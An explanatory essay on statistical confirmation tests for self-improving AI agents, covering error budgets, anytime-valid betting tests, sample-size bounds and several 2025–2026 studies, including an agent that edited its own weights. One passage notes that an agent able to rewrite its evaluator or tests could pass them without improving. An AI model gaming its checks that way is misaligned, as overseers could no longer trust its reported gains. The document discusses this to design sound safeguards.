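A developer with a promising change can adopt it on the forecast alone, test it on a few tasks first, or require it to pass a confirmation test on fresh tasks. The best choice depends on the resources a test takes, the damage a bad change would do before someone removes it, and the value of the improvements that a strict test would reject.

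### When a small test is enough

Suppose the true gains of comparable edits average 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, one of the earlier estimates for the Darwin Gödel Machine. An edit that runs properly then has a 55% chance of helping, and adopting it untested gains 0.5 points on average. If the developer first tests it on 60 tasks, which gives a standard error of 5.5 points, and rejects it when the result is poor, the expected gain rises to about 1.1 points.

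At SWE-bench prices, that test costs 350 dollars, so it pays off if a point is worth more than about 620 dollars. Extending it to 200 tasks adds another 0.3 points and costs about 820 dollars more, which pays off only if a point is worth more than about 2,600 dollars. If a point is worth less than 620 dollars, it makes sense to skip the test and either adopt the edit based on the forecast or drop it.

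The developer also has to decide how good the result must be. If gains and losses matter equally, Hu and Tang show that the best rule for a single decision is to adopt the edit when its measured gain exceeds

threshold = −μ × e² / s²

where μ is the average true gain of comparable edits, s is the standard deviation of those gains and e is the standard error of the test. In the example, the threshold is −1.2 points, so a tiny measured loss is no reason to reject the edit. If comparable edits lose 3 points on average, the threshold rises to +7. A conventional significance test at the 5% level would require about +9 points in both cases, because it ignores the base rate.

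Adopting a bad change often does more harm than adopting a good one does good. If the harm is r times the benefit, the edit's chance of helping should be above r/(1 + r) before the developer adopts it. This threshold is 50% when the harm and benefit are equal and 90% when the harm is nine times as large. A measured gain of 4 points on 60 tasks would raise the chance in the example from 55% to about 70%, which is enough for a prompt edit that the developer can undo the same day, but not for a change that might delete customers' files.

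Being able to undo an edit reduces the damage only if someone notices the problem. A loss of 2 points is hard to see in everyday use, so a bad edit could stay in place for months even though removing it takes one command. Wu and colleagues point out that restoring an old version doesn't recover the resources already used or the improvements that a different search might have found.

### Confirmation with an error budget

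*Statistical Gödel Machines*, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026, describes a confirmation procedure for a long series of edits. The developer chooses a limit δ, such as 5%, on the probability of making even one false adoption in the whole series. This limit is an error budget, and each confirmation test uses up part of it:

1. The system proposes changes and can screen them on development tasks.
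2. It selects a candidate and freezes it, along with the incumbent, the scoring rule, the way of drawing tasks and the statistical test.
3. It opens a numbered confirmation attempt and reserves part of the error budget before seeing any results.
4. It runs both versions on freshly drawn tasks. If the evidence passes the test at the reserved error level, the candidate becomes the new incumbent. Otherwise the incumbent stays.
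5. It records the result and the budget used, including for failed or interrupted attempts. Restarting the program must not reset the count.

One way to divide the budget is

allowance for attempt k = δ / (k(k + 1))

With a budget δ of 5%, the first three attempts get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. The allowances never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts there are, because attempt k gets δ/k − δ/(k + 1) and the intermediate terms cancel when the allowances are added.

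The test in step 4 can be the exact binomial test on fixes and breaks, with the number of tasks fixed in advance. Checking that test after every task and stopping at the first good result would give a bad candidate many chances to pass by luck. An anytime-valid test allows the developer to check continuously. It works like the bets in He's analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine, except that the gambler, again starting with one dollar, stakes a fraction λ of the current wealth on each task whose result changes:

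after a fix: wealth × (1 + λ)

after a break: wealth × (1 − λ)

If the candidate is no better than the current version, these bets are at best fair, and the probability that the gambler ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. If the allowance α is 2.5%, the system adopts the candidate when the gambler reaches 40 dollars.

### Why the guarantee holds, and when

The proof is short. Call the allowance for attempt k α_k. If that attempt's candidate is no better than the incumbent, it passes with probability at most α_k. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities, so

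P(at least one false adoption) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

The attempts don't have to be independent, so the system can use earlier results to decide what to propose next.

An earlier method shows why a shared error budget is needed. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system uses rewards to learn a policy, or rule for choosing actions. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm for which the user sets a minimum performance and an error probability δ. The algorithm returns a policy below the minimum with probability at most δ, and a second version repeats the process to make several improvements. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the error limit for k rounds from 2δ to kδ. With δ at 5%, the corrected limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything.

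The guarantee for a whole series holds only if the confirmation tasks play no part in choosing the candidate. Hu and Tang note that using these tasks to pick the best of several candidates, or reusing them across generations, invalidates the stated error rate. Wu and colleagues allow fresh random draws from a fixed pool of tasks, but the result then applies only to that pool.

The system must also be unable to edit its evaluator, the confirmation data, the test code or the record of the budget. An agent that could rewrite the tests could pass them without improving. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an agent that can't modify any of its safeguards, including the check that accepts only edits to the harness. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) is less strict and permits edits to a local evaluator, but only when the local evaluator's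 results differ from those of the real-world evaluator.

Finally, the goal has to stay the same, and each adopted change has to be a strict improvement. If the rule allowed a loss of 1 point per change, ten approved changes could lower the score by 10 points. The guarantee covers only the average score, so an approved change can still cause a rare disaster.

### Comparison with simpler rules

Wu and colleagues tested the procedure on a program that estimates integrals numerically. An edit changes how many intervals the program divides each integral into, and the score is the share of 36 integrals it estimates within a set tolerance. The true score of every setting is known, so they could count false adoptions exactly. They ran each rule 2,000 times at each of two tolerances, with 40 rounds per run. The brief screen used eight tasks, and candidates that beat the incumbent on it could go on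 to a confirmation test of up to 1,024 tasks.

| Adoption rule | Runs with a false adoption, tolerance 0.001 | Final score, 0.001 | Task pairs per run, 0.001 | Final score, 0.0001 | Task pairs per run, 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief screen only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 | 61.0% | 320 |
| Confirmation at 5% each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 | 61.0% | 859 |
| Confirmation with a shared budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 | 61.0% | 1,021 |
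| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 | 33.3% | 0 |

At the looser tolerance, adopting changes after the brief screen led to at least one false adoption in 76.5% of runs, and all of those runs included a change that made the program worse. Confirmation tests prevented this, but they required about nine times as many evaluations and raised the final score by less than 2 points. At the stricter tolerance, no rule led to a false adoption, and the extra testing had no benefit. Using a separate 5% test each time did as well as the shared budget at both tolerances, so the experiment supports confirmation tests but shows no practical benefit from sharing the budget.

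They also used the shared budget while training an image classifier. The first candidate fixed 3,941 of 25,000 test predictions and broke 954, so the system adopted it. The next had gained 0.4 points on the development images, but in confirmation it fixed 401 predictions and broke 405, so the system rejected it. On separate images, the rejected candidate was only 0.04 points better than the incumbent. Each confirmation took about half a minute of computing, while training each round's candidates took more than an hour. Strict testing clearly makes sense when testing a change takes so much less computing than producing it.

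### How many tasks a confirmation takes

Agent tasks cost much more. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of confirming a true gain of 3 points, with a 5% chance of approving a change that has no effect. Wu and colleagues give a general bound for a fixed number of tasks n, where β is the chance of missing the gain:

n > (2 / gain²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

With a gain of 0.03, α = 0.05 and β = 0.20, the bound is about 20,000 tasks.

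The usual calculation for paired results uses the share of tasks whose results change, q. If the average difference is roughly normal,

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × (q − gain²) / gain²

Here 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for 5% error and 80% power. If 10% of the results change, n is about 680. An exact binomial test needs slightly more, so 700 is a reasonable figure.

The general bound is about 29 times larger, mostly because it allows for any possible spread in the results. Differences between −1 and +1 can have a variance of up to 1, but the variance is only about 0.1 when nine tasks in ten don't change, which accounts for a factor of ten. The remaining factor of about three comes from replacing the normal approximation with a bound on the chance of extreme results that holds for every distribution. A developer can use the smaller number for planning and still use an exact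 test for the decision. The smaller number depends heavily on the estimate of q. If 18% of the results change, the calculation gives about 1,230 tasks.

Sharing an error budget increases these numbers. The table assumes the same 3-point gain, 80% power and 10% of results changing.

| Test | Error allowance | Tasks by the paired calculation | Tasks by the general bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One test on its own | 5% | 680 | 20,000 |
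| Attempt 1 of a series | 2.5% | 860 | 22,600 |
| Attempt 10 | 0.045% | 1,900 | 36,300 |
| Attempt 40 | 0.003% | 2,600 | 44,900 |

If the developer instead uses 700 tasks every time, the chance of confirming the 3-point gain falls from 71% on the first attempt to 21% on the tenth and 7% on the fortieth. A developer who plans at most ten attempts can give each an equal error allowance of 0.5%, which requires about 1,290 tasks per attempt. Only opened attempts use up the total allowance, so using a forecaster to screen out poor candidates saves allowance as well as money.

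Running both versions on 700 tasks costs about $8,200 at SWE-bench prices, compared with about $120 on Polyglot. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, so a developer would have to run some of them more than once and could confirm the gain only for those 500 tasks.

### Tests that stop early

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies an anytime-valid test to each candidate separately. The test works like a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and, on each task whose result changed, bets half their money that the candidate fixed the task rather than broke it. The rule adopts the candidate if the money reaches 20 dollars. This limits the chance of a wrong adoption to 5% for each candidate, but not for the whole run. An obvious improvement can pass quickly, since eight fixes in a row are enough.

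Such large bets work poorly when the gain is small. In the earlier example with 11 fixes and 7 breaks, the gambler would finish with 68 cents. The money tends to grow only if more than 63% of the changed tasks are fixes, and in the example 61% are. With more tasks in the same proportion, the gambler would lose more money, even if the edit is a real improvement. With a stake of 20%, the gambler would typically reach 20 dollars after about 120 changed tasks, or about 680 tasks in total.

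ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen models that revised their own prompts, using 40 tasks to make decisions and 120 others to check them. In runs where the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, PACE adopted only the edit that removed it, while the greedy rule made about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false adoptions. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations. But removing the instruction gained at least 57 points, and an ordinary paired test identified that edit as reliably as PACE did.

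In runs with no large improvement to find, the greedy rule adopted 13 to 21 changes, while PACE adopted fewer than one. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under the greedy rule. Hu and Tang saw similar losses in their exploratory runs but not in their larger, pre-registered study, so greedy adoption seems to lead to unnecessary changes more consistently than to lower scores.

### Testing when the system changes its own conditions

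Deploying an edit can change the tasks and results that an agent later encounters. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) presents SEA, an architecture that accounts for this. SEA calculates a lower confidence limit on the edited version's gain, then subtracts a penalty based on how much its score distribution differs from the current version's. It shares an error budget across an unlimited number of attempts and keeps the current version when the evidence is insufficient.

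The individual methods have proofs, but Sengupta doesn't prove that the combination keeps false adoptions within the budget. The rule might also never adopt any change. Sengupta left it out of the live SWE-bench runs because it took too long, so SEA's reported gains of 4 and 5 solved tasks out of 52 are not evidence that the rule works.

SEA usefully separates the decision to adopt a harness from the decision to submit its patch for the task. If a rejected harness produced a good patch, the system can still submit the patch and test the harness again later.

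### Separate limits for fixes and breaks

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, an analysis originally called Safe Harness, set separate requirements for failing and passing tasks. Let Z be the share of tasks that currently fail, L the points that the candidate adds to the total score through those tasks, and D the average size of the change on passing tasks, in either direction. Then

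net gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D

In the earlier example, L is 11 points, Z is 40% and D is 7/60, or 11.7 points, so the net gain is at least 11 − 0.6 × 11.7 = 4 points. The bound is exact here because every change on a passing task was a break.

Cai and colleagues' first rule sets a maximum for D and treats the whole permitted change as a loss. This limits how far the system can verifiably improve. If the maximum is 10 points, the rule can't approve any further change once the agent passes about 91% of its tasks, because fixing every remaining failure would gain less than the assumed loss. Measurement errors lower the limit further. A second rule uses the candidate's measured losses instead and can approve improvements above that limit. Cai and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of tests needed grows at least in inverse proportion to the gap between the current score and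 a perfect one.

### Useful changes that strict tests reject

The main objection to confirmation tests is that they reject real improvements, and there is good evidence for this. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations with small gains, runs using the shared budget adopted an average of 0.32 useful changes, compared with 1.30 for runs using a separate 5% test each time. The final improvement was about a quarter as large. The shared budget reduced the share of runs with a false adoption from 3.95% to 0.15%, but nearly all the false adoptions it prevented were of changes with no effect. Wu and colleagues also prove that in this setting, with a limit on the tasks per attempt, a system that runs forever will adopt only a finite number of changes.

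Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. Of 96 independently generated edits, 38.5% met a target on separate tasks (90% interval 13.5% to 64.6%), but only 2 passed validation on 48 tasks. The 38.5% overstates the number of missed improvements, because the target allowed an average change of 50 points on passing tasks and so didn't guarantee a net gain. They reran three promising edits that the system had not adopted and confirmed one, with a gain of at least 5.6 points on those tasks. That edit had failed validation because the measured contribution from the failing tasks was 14.6 points but its lower confidence limit was 3.8, below the required 5.

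Stricter rules also did no better than greedy adoption over complete runs in Hu and Tang's experiments. ZayxShawn advises against a strict test when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one would be worse than adopting a bad change.

It makes sense to match the test to the change. For inexpensive, reversible edits, the Bayesian threshold is a better guide than a 5% error limit. A shared error budget suits changes that are hard to undo, or systems where even one false adoption would be serious. Developers can also archive rejected candidates, since candidates often fail only because the test was too small.

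Another option is to test several small edits together. If an edit changes 10% of the results, confirming a 1-point gain takes about 6,200 tasks. If three such edits together change 20% of the results and gain 3 points, confirming the combined gain takes about 1,370 tasks. But a bundle can pass even if one of its edits is harmful.

### An agent that confirmed a change to its own weights

In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (November 2026) used reserved tasks to confirm edits to a model's weights. Their agent, a 27-billion-parameter language model, does household tasks in a text-based simulation. During breaks between periods of work, which they call nights, the agent studies its record and can rewrite part of its own network without training.

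One night, the agent found that 1,366 of the 4,418 steps in its practice episodes had ended without an action because it had kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens. It identified a direction in its activations that separated concise replies from these unfinished ones, and edited one attention layer along that direction. After 13 paired tests against the unedited version, the edit went through a final confirmation test on 256 tasks that the agent had not been able to use that night. The share of wasted steps fell by 6.3 percentage points, and the agent kept the edit.

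Fan and colleagues ran thousands of episodes with each version of the agent. On held-out tasks, the edited agent completed 45.2% of episodes and the original 41.6%, a gain they report as statistically significant. The share of wasted steps fell from 45.9% to 39.5%. With 3,000 independent episodes per version, the 95% interval for the 3.6-point difference in completion would be roughly 1 to 6 points. Pairing the episodes would narrow that interval, but similarities between episodes of the same task could widen it.

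This was the only edit the agent kept in four nights. On another night, its own small tests suggested that an edit helped it complete more tasks, but the results on the reserved tasks didn't support this, so it withdrew the edit. A model with 9 billion parameters edited itself without running any tests, and its edit failed the confirmation. One successful edit is too few to estimate how often the procedure wrongly adopts an edit, and these results don't show whether any of the withdrawn edits would have helped.
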